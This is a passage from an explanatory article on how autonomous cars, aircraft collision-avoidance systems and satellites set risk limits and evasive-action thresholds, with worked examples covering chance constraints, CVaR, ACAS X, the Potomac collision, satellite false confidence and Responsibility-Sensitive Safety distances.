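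The shares of the risk budget needn't be equal. Ono and colleagues compare the planner to a racing driver who may hit the wall with a probability of at most 0.1 per cent. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but almost none on a straight, so a good driver keeps a narrow margin at corners and a wide one elsewhere. When the risk is divided in the best way, a little more of it would save the same amount of time at every point where the driver takes any. An optimal limit on the whole route therefore works like a single price for risk along it. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) also divides its risk budget into shares that add up to no more than the total.

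Adding up the risks of the steps is cautious because it counts overlapping failures more than once. If the 100 steps fail independently, the true risk is 0.9995 in 1,000, almost as much as the designer allowed. If a single error in the car's position would cause a violation at every step, the true risk is 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of what the designer allowed.

Ono and colleagues think most practical problems are close to the favourable case, since hitting something at one step doesn't usually imply hitting something at another. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) argues that the method neglects correlation between steps and becomes more cautious as steps are added. This seems right for a car that plans in tenths of a second, because a position error often lasts longer than that. Dividing the same ten seconds into 1,000 steps would widen the margin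 from 85 to 95 centimetres, although the danger is the same. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) avoids the split by using the probability for the whole sequence, and achieves a better trade-off between cost and safety in a simulated steering task.

A limit on harm covers only the period of operation the designer set it for. For example, a limit of 5 in 100,000 on the chance of a collision per pass still allows an expected 500 collisions over 10 million passes.

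### Why a limit on average harm doesn't bound the tail

The constrained Markov decision process limits average harm, so it can allow a manoeuvre that has a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose the designer allows an average harm of 1 per pass. Fast exceeds that limit with 2, and Medium meets it with 0.1. A manoeuvre with a 1 in 10 million chance of a harm of 10 million, perhaps a crash into a crowded bus stop, also meets it. Ono and colleagues criticise the framework for this reason. Counting harm as 1 for a trip with a collision and 0 for any other trip avoids the criticism, because the average is then the probability of a collision, but it again ignores severity.

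Limiting CVaR instead of the average helps only with harms that are not much rarer than the tail share, β. If the only possible harm has a probability below β, CVaR is the average harm divided by β. At β = 0.001, CVaR is 1,000 for the bus-stop manoeuvre and 2,000 for a fast pass, so any limit that excludes the manoeuvre also excludes the fast pass. To forbid the manoeuvre but allow the fast pass, the designer has to limit the worst possible harm directly, for instance with a lower top speed near crowds.

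### Rules in strict order

A rulebook is a list of rules with priorities. In the version of Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, each rule has its own risk measure and threshold, and only the excess counts:

violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

The planner compares two paths on the most important rule and turns to lesser rules only if they tie. A chance constraint is a rulebook with two levels, and its top rule counts only the risk above a threshold. Beside the van, with a threshold of 5 in 100,000, Fast exceeds the threshold by 5 in 100,000. Medium and Slow don't exceed it, so they tie, and the rule on delay picks Medium. Without a threshold, even a tiny difference in collision risk would decide the choice, so the lower rules would rarely matter.

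In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that one of them enters the road whatever the car does. There is a further 0.9 per cent chance that someone crosses if the car slows at all, because they take the slowing as an invitation, and another 1 per cent chance that someone crosses only if it brakes hard. The measure of harm is the square of the speed at impact.

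| Path | Chance of a collision | Harm if it happens | Average harm | Lesser rules it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1 in 1,000 | 225 | 0.225 | none |
| Brake gently | 1 in 100 | 175 | 1.75 | traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | none | 0 | traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep speed, move 1 metre sideways | 0 | none | 0 | lane keeping |

Collisions rank above lane keeping, which ranks above traffic flow and comfort. Each path except the sideways one, which needs some tolerance for leaving the lane, can come first under a strict lane rule:

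| Measure of collision risk | Threshold | Lane departure tolerated | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, β = 0.001 | 0 | none | Keep speed |
| VaR, β below 0.001 | 0 | none | Brake hard |
| VaR, β below 0.001 | 0 | 1 metre | Move sideways |
| Worst case | from 175 to just under 225 | none | Brake gently |

The oddest result is in the last row, where the designer limits only the worst impact. The resulting car hits people ten times as often as one that keeps its speed, but at 48 km/h instead of 54. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best under every measure, and values the rulebook because it makes the reason for each choice explicit.

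The probabilities are invented, and the example makes hard braking look safer than it is. At 4.5 metres per second squared the car stops after exactly 25 metres, so even a half-second reaction time would cause a collision. Moving sideways looks harmless because the example has no oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn was thinking of an incident in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

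### Limits on how fast a margin may shrink

A control barrier function, *h*, measures how far the machine is from breaking a limit. It is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. The controller has to satisfy

rate of change of *h* + κ*h* ≥ 0

so that the margin shrinks more slowly as it runs out. Take *h* as the distance to a pedestrian minus 3 metres, with κ at 1 per second. Eight metres away, *h* is 5 and the car may approach at up to 5 metres per second. Five metres away, it may approach at only 2.

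In practice the function filters another controller's commands. For each one, the filter outputs the closest command that satisfies the condition. If the planner's command is 8 metres per second and the maximum is 5, the car does 5, while a command of 4 goes through unchanged. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that applies CVaR to uncertain positions, which the team ran on a full-sized vehicle. It improved the success rate by an average of 12.7 per cent over a standard filter.

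The guarantee holds only if the car can brake hard enough. A car approaching at the highest permitted speed has to decelerate at κ times its current speed. At 10 metres per second and κ = 1, that means braking at 10 metres per second squared, which many cars can't do. With κ = 0.5, the car has to slow down sooner, reaching 5 metres per second at the same distance, but it then needs only a quarter of the braking, or 2.5 metres per second squared.

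### When no action meets the limit

If a pedestrian steps out three metres in front of a moving car, every available action may exceed the risk limit. A plain chance constraint then has no solution, but a multiplier can at least warn that no action is safe. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) learns a multiplier for each driving situation. It is zero where the limit makes no difference, finite on the boundary, and infinite where no action is safe.

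The usual remedy is a slack variable, an amount by which the controller may exceed the limit in return for a penalty. That penalty is again a price on harm, and its size determines how readily the car takes risks. A rulebook needs no penalty because it picks the path that exceeds the limit by the least. Designers can also require every plan to include a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop in the lane, which the car carries out if it finds no acceptable new plan. How safe the fallback is depends on the accuracy of the forecast used to plan it.

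*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) describes a controller that counts a step as good if it satisfies the barrier condition with at least 1 unit to spare, and as bad otherwise. Its risk budget allows one bad step in any five, with a violation of at most 3.8. Four good steps add at least 4 units to the margin, or slightly less after decay, which is enough to offset the bad one. The controller can switch from a relaxed filter to a cautious one based on CVaR at β = 0.05. One version switches as soon as the budget is used up, and another waits until the relaxed filter also fails to find a solution.

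The hardest test consisted of 300 simulated runs, each with three pedestrians whose measured positions could be wrong by up to 5 metres in each direction. A run succeeded if the car stayed more than 2.8 metres from every pedestrian.

| Filter | Success | Average closest distance | Average distance from planned route | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m | 22 ms |
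| Strict CVaR limit | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m | 56 ms |
| Budget, switch on failure | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m | 24 ms |
| Budget, switch when used up | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m | 26 ms |

The budget preserved most of the safety of the strict limit at less than half the computing time. Still, a 98 per cent success rate means about 6 failures in 300 runs, while 94 and 96 per cent mean about 18 and 12. The relaxed filter was a weak baseline because it treated the noisy positions as accurate. The distances cover only successful runs, so they exclude the third of the relaxed filter's runs that failed. Chang and colleagues also state that switching can't save a car once it has no safe action available.

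A strict limit can stop the machine altogether when its forecast of what people might do is so uncertain that every path looks too dangerous. Roboticists call this the "frozen robot problem". Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, tested four controllers at simulated merges and junctions. Their own controller makes small movements to find out how another driver will react, and relaxes its limit on tail risk as its predictions of that driver become more certain.

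| Controller | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the best estimate only | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed CVaR limit | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probes, without the adaptive limit | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Probes, with the adaptive limit | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

The fixed limit led to the fewest collisions and the slowest runs. About 13 per cent of its runs ended in neither success nor a collision, against 6 per cent with the adaptive limit. Excessive caution can't be the only cause of such runs, because the controller that ignored uncertainty had 16 per cent. For a designer who cares mainly about collisions, the fixed limit is still the better choice here, since the adaptive limit saved 2.3 seconds but had a collision rate 0.4 percentage points higher.

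### A checker that can overrule the planner

Modern planners are too complex for anyone to inspect every decision they might make. A common answer is the "doer-checker" design, which Jack Weast of Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye presents in *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*. An AI-based planner proposes an action, and a separate checker tests it against a short set of rules, in this case Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If the action fails, the checker imposes a fixed response, such as braking until the car is again at a safe distance.

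Engineers can retrain the planner without rewriting the safety rules. They can also analyse the checker thoroughly, so they need to trust the planner less, but this advantage shrinks if the checker is itself a learned system, as Waymo's validation layer is. The checker also needs authority to act in time, and it can cause harm if it acts wrongly. For example, a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

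Separating the checker from the planner adds little protection if both rely on the same model of the car's surroundings. In the Tempe crash, a checker that used Uber's mistaken predictions of the woman's path would have accepted the plan until it was nearly too late. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, had its own radar and could have served as an independent check.

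## How likely must a collision be before a machine takes evasive action?

The designer of a checker has to choose how likely a collision must be before the checker brakes the car, because braking for every faint possibility would hardly let the car move and waiting for certainty would mean braking too late. The same problem is simpler for airliners and satellites than for cars on city streets, and engineers in those fields have published much of their reasoning.

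### The cost-ratio threshold

Let *p* be the probability of a collision if the machine carries on, *L* the harm a collision would do and *C* the cost of evasive action. If the action always works, carrying on has an expected cost of *pL* and acting costs *C*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C* / *L*

Slowing from high to medium speed beside the parked van causes a 3-second delay. A collision at medium speed is a fifth as likely and a quarter as harmful, so slowing avoids 19,000 of the 20,000 units of harm. Slowing is therefore better on average only if the probability of a collision at high speed is above 3/19,000, or about 1.6 in 10,000. The true probability is 1 in 10,000, so Fast is better on average.

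Evasive action sometimes fails, and sometimes it does harm of its own. If it prevents a share *e* of the collisions and causes a new, equally harmful one with probability *q*, the condition becomes

*p* > (*C*/*L* + *q*) / *e*

Suppose the time lost to hard braking counts as a harm of 2 and a collision as a harm of 20,000. If braking always prevents the collision, it is justified once the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. If braking works only half the time, that threshold doubles. If braking always works but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an equally bad collision from behind, the threshold is 22 in 10,000, and the time lost hardly affects it.

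When the threshold is low, nearly every alarm is false. A car that brakes whenever the risk is exactly 1 in 10,000 brakes unnecessarily 9,999 times for each collision it prevents. The formula uses the same *C* for each false alarm, however many came before. That is a poor assumption when a person has to carry out the manoeuvre, because people stop trusting a system that repeatedly gives false alarms. If pilots ignore half of all alarms, *e* falls by half.

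The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose somebody at the kerb will step out with probability 1 in 1,000. Braking now costs 10, while never braking has an expected cost of 20. But if the sensors will show in half a second what the person is doing, and braking then would still prevent 80 per cent of collisions, the expected cost of waiting is 0.001 × (10 + 0.2 × 20,000), or about 4. Waiting is the best choice as long as late braking would prevent more than half of the collisions. Uber's one-second suppression of braking in Tempe was a wait of this kind, but it began with only 1.2 seconds left before impact.

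### The older aircraft system

Two mid-air collisions over California, in 1978 and 1986, led the United States to require an automatic warning system on large aircraft. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio. TCAS can give the crew a traffic advisory, which is a prompt to look for another aircraft, or a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as to climb or to stop descending.

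TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and raises an alarm if the time to the closest approach and the expected miss distance are both below set limits. It doesn't estimate the probability of a collision. It then projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more room. In that direction, it chooses the mildest command that achieves a required vertical separation, such as 400 feet (120 metres).

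Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and both crews obey. Obedience matters because TCAS is designed on the assumption that crews will obey. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS command to climb. The other crew was also descending, as TCAS had commanded. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing the second crew's command, but its logic didn't allow that.

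TCAS also raises many needless alarms. In more than four years of US monitoring, over 80 per cent of its resolution advisories came during normal, safe operations. About half came when two aircraft were passing 500 feet apart vertically, with the pilots keeping clear of each other by eye. Engineers found it hard to remove these alarms because changing one rule could have unexpected effects elsewhere. The latest version contained few changes but took nearly six years.

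### A table of expected costs

The successor, ACAS X, minimises expected cost. Its designers wrote the problem as a Markov decision process. In the version that gives vertical commands, it has these parts:

- **State:** the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the command now in force, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.
- **Actions:** the available commands, including none.
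- **Probabilities:** the other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay.
- **Costs:** a large one for a near-collision, and small ones for issuing a command, strengthening it or reversing it.

A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment the aircraft would meet. In a small example with invented numbers, altitude is divided into steps. Without a command, the aircraft rises one step in the next second with probability ¼, falls one step with probability ¼, and otherwise stays level. With a command to climb, it rises one step with probability ½, rises two with probability ¼, and otherwise stays level. Each second under a command adds a penalty of 10, and being at the same altitude as the other aircraft when they meet adds a penalty of 1,000.

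With one second to go and the aircraft level with each other, doing nothing costs 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, and climbing costs 10 + 0.25 × 1,000 = 260. The computer stores the lower number, 260, as the cost of that state. From one step above, climbing costs 10. With two seconds to go, the computer uses these stored numbers as the costs of the positions the aircraft may reach, so climbing from level costs 10 + 0.25 × 260 + 0.5 × 10 = 80. Descending is the mirror image of climbing. Repeating the calculation for each earlier second gives the following table.

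| Seconds to go | Level: do nothing | Level: climb | One step above: do nothing | One step above: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 260 | 250 | 10 |
| 2 | 135 | 80 | 70 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 46.3 | 36.9 | 26.9 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 15.9 |

No single probability threshold can reproduce the table. With four seconds to go, an aircraft one step above should already climb, but a level one should wait, even though it is more likely to collide if nobody ever acts (27 per cent, against 22 per cent for the aircraft one step above). The level aircraft should wait because it may soon drift up or down, and then the better direction will be clear.

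The full ACAS X calculation also shows this delay for aircraft at nearly the same altitude. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The delay prevents some needless alarms and some commands that the system would later have to reverse.

The real problem can need up to 10 million states, but in 2012 an ordinary desktop computer could solve it in about ten minutes. The resulting table took up 300 megabytes. On board, ACAS X looks up its situation in the table once a second. Since its sensors are imprecise, it considers several possible states, averages their table entries weighted by probability, and picks the command with the lowest average cost. When there are several other aircraft, it uses a worst-case rule, rating each command by its highest cost for any one of them.

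### Tuning the costs

The designers set the costs by trial and revision rather than deriving them from the value of a life or the price of a disrupted approach. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how they adjusted the costs over fifteen months and nine versions. After each version, they ran ACAS X and TCAS through the same simulated encounters, listed what pilots would find unacceptable, and changed the costs. They required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

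The first version reversed its commands nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite, which ruled it out. The first three versions also gave fewer alarms than TCAS but more commands to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight most. The team therefore raised the general penalty for an alarm and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the commanded vertical speed and the current one. Milder commands, such as levelling off, then replaced many of the disruptive ones.

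Engineers measure safety by the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision when aircraft use the system divided by the probability when they don't. In a near-collision, two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X, ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% |
| Near-collisions the system failed to prevent | 1.90% | 0.67% |
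| Near-collisions the system caused | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Alarms | | 59% fewer |
| Commands to climb or descend | | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | | 65% fewer |
| Commands strengthened later | | 6% more |

ACAS X itself caused more than half of the near-collisions that remained when it was in use, so *q* in the threshold formula is too large to ignore here. ACAS X had to strengthen its commands more often because it starts with the mildest one that seems safe.

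The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. A year earlier, Kochenderfer and colleagues had reported 47 per cent less collision risk and 40 per cent fewer alarms, with a risk ratio for TCAS of 9.0 per cent instead of 3.6. Later studies by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found a safety gain of only 20 per cent, with 65 per cent fewer alarms, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Holland and colleagues report 59 per cent fewer alarms in their summary but 50 per cent elsewhere. Their count probably understates the alarms from ACAS X, because it comes from more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had raised an alarm and so misses any in which only ACAS X would have done so.

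This way of setting costs resembles the "cost function hacking" that Majumdar and Pavone object to, because the team kept adjusting the numbers until the behaviour looked right. The team did at least use fixed measures of good behaviour and compare every version with a system that pilots already used. But nobody can tell from the result how many needless alarms the designers would have accepted to prevent one collision.

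ACAS X is an approved standard, but airlines were not yet flying with it at the start of 2026. The technical standard for ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS on airliners, dates from 2018. The NTSB reports that Boeing and Airbus wouldn't install ACAS Xa until European regulators recognised it, which they did in March 2025. It also reports that no rule requires airlines to switch.

### The collision near Washington

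On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet's TCAS gave the crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact. It issued no instruction to climb because it gives no resolution advisories below about 900 feet (270 metres) during a descent. According to an NTSB presentation (2026), the airline had adopted FAA guidance that instructed pilots to look for the other aircraft but prohibited them from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone.

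Below 900 feet, the designers had in effect set the cost-ratio rule's threshold so high that no probability of collision could reach it. They did this mainly to prevent false alarms, because early versions had told arriving crews to avoid aircraft waiting on the ground to take off. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of these alarms can be filtered out, but the NTSB found that the cut-off altitudes "were never adjusted". FlightGlobal's *Collision inquiry seeks lower altitude threshold for inhibiting alerts* gives another reason: evasive manoeuvres close to the ground are themselves risky. That risk justifies a higher threshold at low altitude, but it justifies a complete block only if a command would do more harm than good even when a collision is almost certain.

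The NTSB's investigators simulated the accident with newer equipment. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, presents the results:

| Equipment | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with the cut-off lowered to 300 feet | Risk of a near-collision more than 90% lower |
| A helicopter version of ACAS X on the helicopter, with the jet's TCAS unchanged | Risk of a near-collision more than 50% lower |

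ACAS Xa has the same cut-off altitudes as TCAS, so installing it would have given the crew an earlier warning but still no command. In this case, the cut-off mattered more than the method for choosing commands. But the simulations measure only the benefit of lowering the cut-off. Wagner gives no figure for the extra false alarms or for the danger of sudden manoeuvres at 300 feet. A regulator would need both figures to judge whether 300 feet is the right altitude.

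TCAS is the last of several layers of protection, and the others had already failed. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. A helicopter route ran close to a runway's approach path. After a near-collision in 2013, a working group of controllers had asked for the route to be moved.

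### When worse tracking makes a satellite look safer

Satellite operators do use a probability threshold. When tracking data suggest that two objects will pass close to each other, the operator calculates the probability of a collision and moves the satellite if it is too high. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, set out the standard calculation:

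1. Estimate the positions of both objects at their closest approach, and the uncertainty of each estimate.
2. Subtract one position from the other to get the estimated miss distance, *D*, and combine the uncertainties.
3. View the encounter along the direction of relative motion, so that it becomes a flat picture. A collision happens if the true miss distance is smaller than *R*, the combined radius of the two objects.
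4. Spread the probability over this picture as a bell curve centred on the estimate, and add up the part that lies within the collision disc.

If the uncertainty has the same standard deviation, *S*, in every direction and is much larger than *R*, the result is close to

*p* ≈ (*R*² / 2*S*²) × exp(−*D*² / 2*S*²)

If two objects have a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss distance of 200 metres, the probability of collision depends on the uncertainty in that estimate. With an uncertainty of 50 metres, the probability is about 7 in a million, because an error of 200 metres is very unlikely. With an uncertainty of 141 metres, it rises to about 9 in 10,000. With an uncertainty of 2 kilometres, it falls to about 12 in a million. This fall, called probability dilution, happens because the probability is spread over such a large area that little of it lies within the 10-metre-radius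 disc where the objects would collide.

An operator using a threshold of 1 in 10,000 moves the satellite only if the uncertainty about the two objects' positions is between about 65 and 690 metres. Below that range, the operator tracks both objects well enough to have a good reason not to move. The operator also leaves the satellite in place above that range, despite having almost no idea where the objects are.

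### False confidence

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution results from a deeper fault, which is treating the satellites' paths as random. The satellites will either collide or miss, and only the measurements contain random error. We should therefore ask how often the method warns of a collision when the satellites are on course to collide.

The formula above implies that when two satellites are heading for a direct hit, the operator wrongly decides not to maneuver with a probability of 2*S*² × threshold / *R*², capped at 1.

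| Uncertainty | Collisions missed at a threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Collisions missed at 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.5% | 0.0015% |
| 141 m | 4% | 0.012% |
| 500 m | 50% | 0.15% |
| 2 km | 100% | 2.4% |

When the uncertainty exceeds about 707 metres, the higher threshold never triggers an alarm, even if the estimate is a direct hit. When the uncertainty is 2 kilometres, the operator is always at least 99.998 per cent confident that the satellites will miss, even if they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues call this "false confidence". They prove that it affects every method that expresses uncertainty about a fixed fact as an ordinary probability, because there is always some false statement that the method is likely to rate as highly probable.

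A Bayesian can reply that the low probability is correct. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016), which presents dilution as a case of the same fault, notes that the standard calculation is what Bayesian statistics gives if all relative positions are equally likely before tracking. If that is roughly true of passing debris, then about 12 in a million encounters with an estimated miss of 200 metres and an uncertainty of 2 kilometres end in a collision. Moving the satellite every time would take some 80,000 manoeuvres per collision avoided, so if a collision is as bad as 10,000 manoeuvres, it is better not to move.

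Both calculations are right, but the Bayesian one counts collisions per encounter, while Balch and colleagues count the share of collisions that go undetected. Bad tracking spreads the same number of collisions over far more encounters that look alike, until none of them seems worth a manoeuvre. An operator who looks only at the probability of collision in each encounter might conclude that the fleet is safe, when its warning system has stopped detecting collisions. The false-confidence argument is therefore a strong objection to treating a low probability as proof of safety. It is a weaker argument for moving the satellite, because it leaves out the downsides of manoeuvring.

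As a remedy, Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region of uncertainty around each satellite and manoeuvring whenever the two regions overlap. The size of the regions caps the share of collisions that go undetected. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, propose a statistical test instead. The test assumes that the miss distance is dangerously small and treats the encounter as safe only if the data contradict that assumption strongly enough. In a simplified version, if the estimated miss distance is 200 metres, the operator calculates how often a direct hit would produce an estimate at least that large, and leaves the satellite on course only if the answer is below 1 per cent.

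| Uncertainty | Collision probability | Move at 1 in 10,000? | Chance of such an estimate if a direct hit is coming | Move under the 1% test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 7 in a million | No | 0.03% | No |
| 141 m | 9 in 10,000 | Yes | 37% | Yes |
| 2 km | 12 in a million | No | 99.5% | Yes |

The test removes dilution, but it can require a very large number of manoeuvres. With an uncertainty of 2 kilometres, the operator would have to move for every object with an estimated miss below about 6 kilometres. If objects pass at random, roughly one in 370,000 of those would have hit the satellite. If there is time, it would usually be better to track the object again, because cutting the uncertainty to 50 metres would settle most of these cases without a manoeuvre. Waiting gave the car at the kerb the same advantage.

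### The threshold for Starlink

Some operators set a very low threshold. In a report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) states that its Starlink satellites manoeuvre when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, compared with an industry standard of 1 in 10,000. The satellites also use criteria based on miss distance. From December 2025 to May 2026, the fleet made 207,152 such manoeuvres, or about one every eight days for each newer satellite and one every ten days for each older one.

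By the cost-ratio rule, a threshold of 3 in 10 million implies that a collision is at least as bad as 3.3 million manoeuvres, whereas the industry standard implies a figure of 10,000. The choice of *L* depends on whose losses the operator counts. An operator that counts only the loss of its own satellite could hardly justify the higher figure. But debris from a collision also endangers other operators' satellites and the rest of SpaceX's fleet, which is the largest of any operator.

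The number of manoeuvres is a poor measure of danger because it depends so much on the threshold. According to Space Intel Report, Starlink made only 2,219 manoeuvres in an earlier six-month period, when its threshold was 1 in 100,000, and SpaceX said the count reflected its own standard more than the risk in orbit. The fleet has also grown since then. If each of the 207,152 recent manoeuvres had responded to a risk exactly at the newer threshold of 3 in 10 million, they would have prevented an average of 0.06 collisions in total. The true figure is probably higher, since many of the risks must have been well above the threshold.

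A threshold for taking evasive action in each encounter doesn't cap the total risk, which rises with the number of satellites. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* reports that Starlink grew from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 in June 2026, and quotes a warning that a collision may come "in spite of all those maneuvers".

A low threshold helps against dilution. In the example with an uncertainty of 2 kilometres, the calculated probability of 12 in a million is 40 times the Starlink threshold, so the satellite would manoeuvre. A low threshold helps much less when an operator claims to know a position more precisely than it does. SpaceX complains that some operators publish "overly optimistic" uncertainties for their satellites. Suppose the real uncertainty in the example is 141 metres, but the published figures imply 30 metres. The calculated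 probability drops from 9 in 10,000 to far less than one in a billion, and the satellite would not manoeuvre under either threshold.

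## Where do the numbers in a self-driving car's safe distance come from?

In traffic, almost every car would hit the one in front if that car stopped suddenly enough. A threshold on collision probability is hard to use because nobody knows how likely a particular driver is to brake hard in the next second. Many designers instead set a minimum distance, calculated from assumptions about how quickly each car reacts and how hard it brakes.

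### The following distance, term by term

The best-known calculation comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules that Mobileye's checker applies to a planner's proposals. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) imagine that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may be speeding up until it does, and may then brake more gently than the front car. The safe distance must be long enough for it to stop without touching the front car.

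Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for the 0.5 seconds it takes to respond, then brakes at 4. The front car brakes at 8.

| Part of the calculation | Working | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during the response, at constant speed | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Extra travel because it accelerates | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 |
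| Rear car's braking distance, now from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 |
| Safe distance | | 40.4 |

In general,

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*)

where *v* and *w* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a* is the acceleration during it, and *b* and *B* are the braking of the rear and front cars. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

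| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| No acceleration during the response | 35 m |
| Response of 1 second | 57 m |
| Own braking of 8 | 13 m |

The speeds are the same in every row, so the distance varies from 13 to 57 metres only because the assumptions differ. The rear car's braking matters most. A designer whose car can brake at 8 m/s² may still assume 4 m/s², because assuming 8 commits the car to braking that hard whenever the driver in front does, on any road surface. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* describes this value, *b*, as the least braking we can reasonably expect from a human driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would allow a higher value for a robotic car.

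*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the formula can give too short a distance, and corrects the formula. The original formula compares only where the two cars stop. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², it gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car needs less room to stop. But the rear car is still speeding up when the front car begins to slow, so it would hit the front car before either had stopped. The corrected formula also checks the moment when the two speeds are equal, and gives a safe distance of 1.9 metres.

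### What the rule guarantees

No car can be absolutely safe. On a busy motorway, a car with others on all sides cannot stop one of them from steering into it. RSS is therefore meant to guarantee only that a car following its rules will never cause a collision, though it may still be involved in one.

RSS treats a situation as dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars travelling side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise, but they are safe if they keep enough sideways distance. If a car falls below the safe following distance in its own lane, it must respond as the formula assumed, by accelerating no faster than *a* during the response time and then braking at *b* or harder. It will then stop in time, provided the front car brakes no harder than *B*. The proof depends only on current positions and speeds, so the car doesn't have to guess what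 the other driver intends. The required response also follows the direction of the lane, not the other car's position, so braking for one neighbour can't conflict with the response to another.

The guarantee covers only planning. It fails if the car misjudges a distance or a speed, takes longer than ρ to respond, or can't brake at *b*. If the car in front brakes harder than *B*, the rear car may still hit it, but under RSS the front driver is responsible.

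When a car has to enter the oncoming lane to get round a parked van, both it and any oncoming car must be able to stop before they collide. RSS expects the car on the wrong side to brake harder. Two cars travelling at 50 km/h need 79 metres between them if both accelerate at 2 m/s² during a 0.5-second response time, after which the car on the wrong side brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 3 m/s².

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

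Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define *B* as an upper bound on the behaviour one can reasonably expect from other road users, rather than as a physical limit. According to Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which explains the settings in a software library for RSS, German driving schools teach 8 metres per second squared as a rule of thumb for hard braking, but modern cars can brake at 12. Setting *B* to 12 increases the safe distance in the example from 40 to 49 metres.

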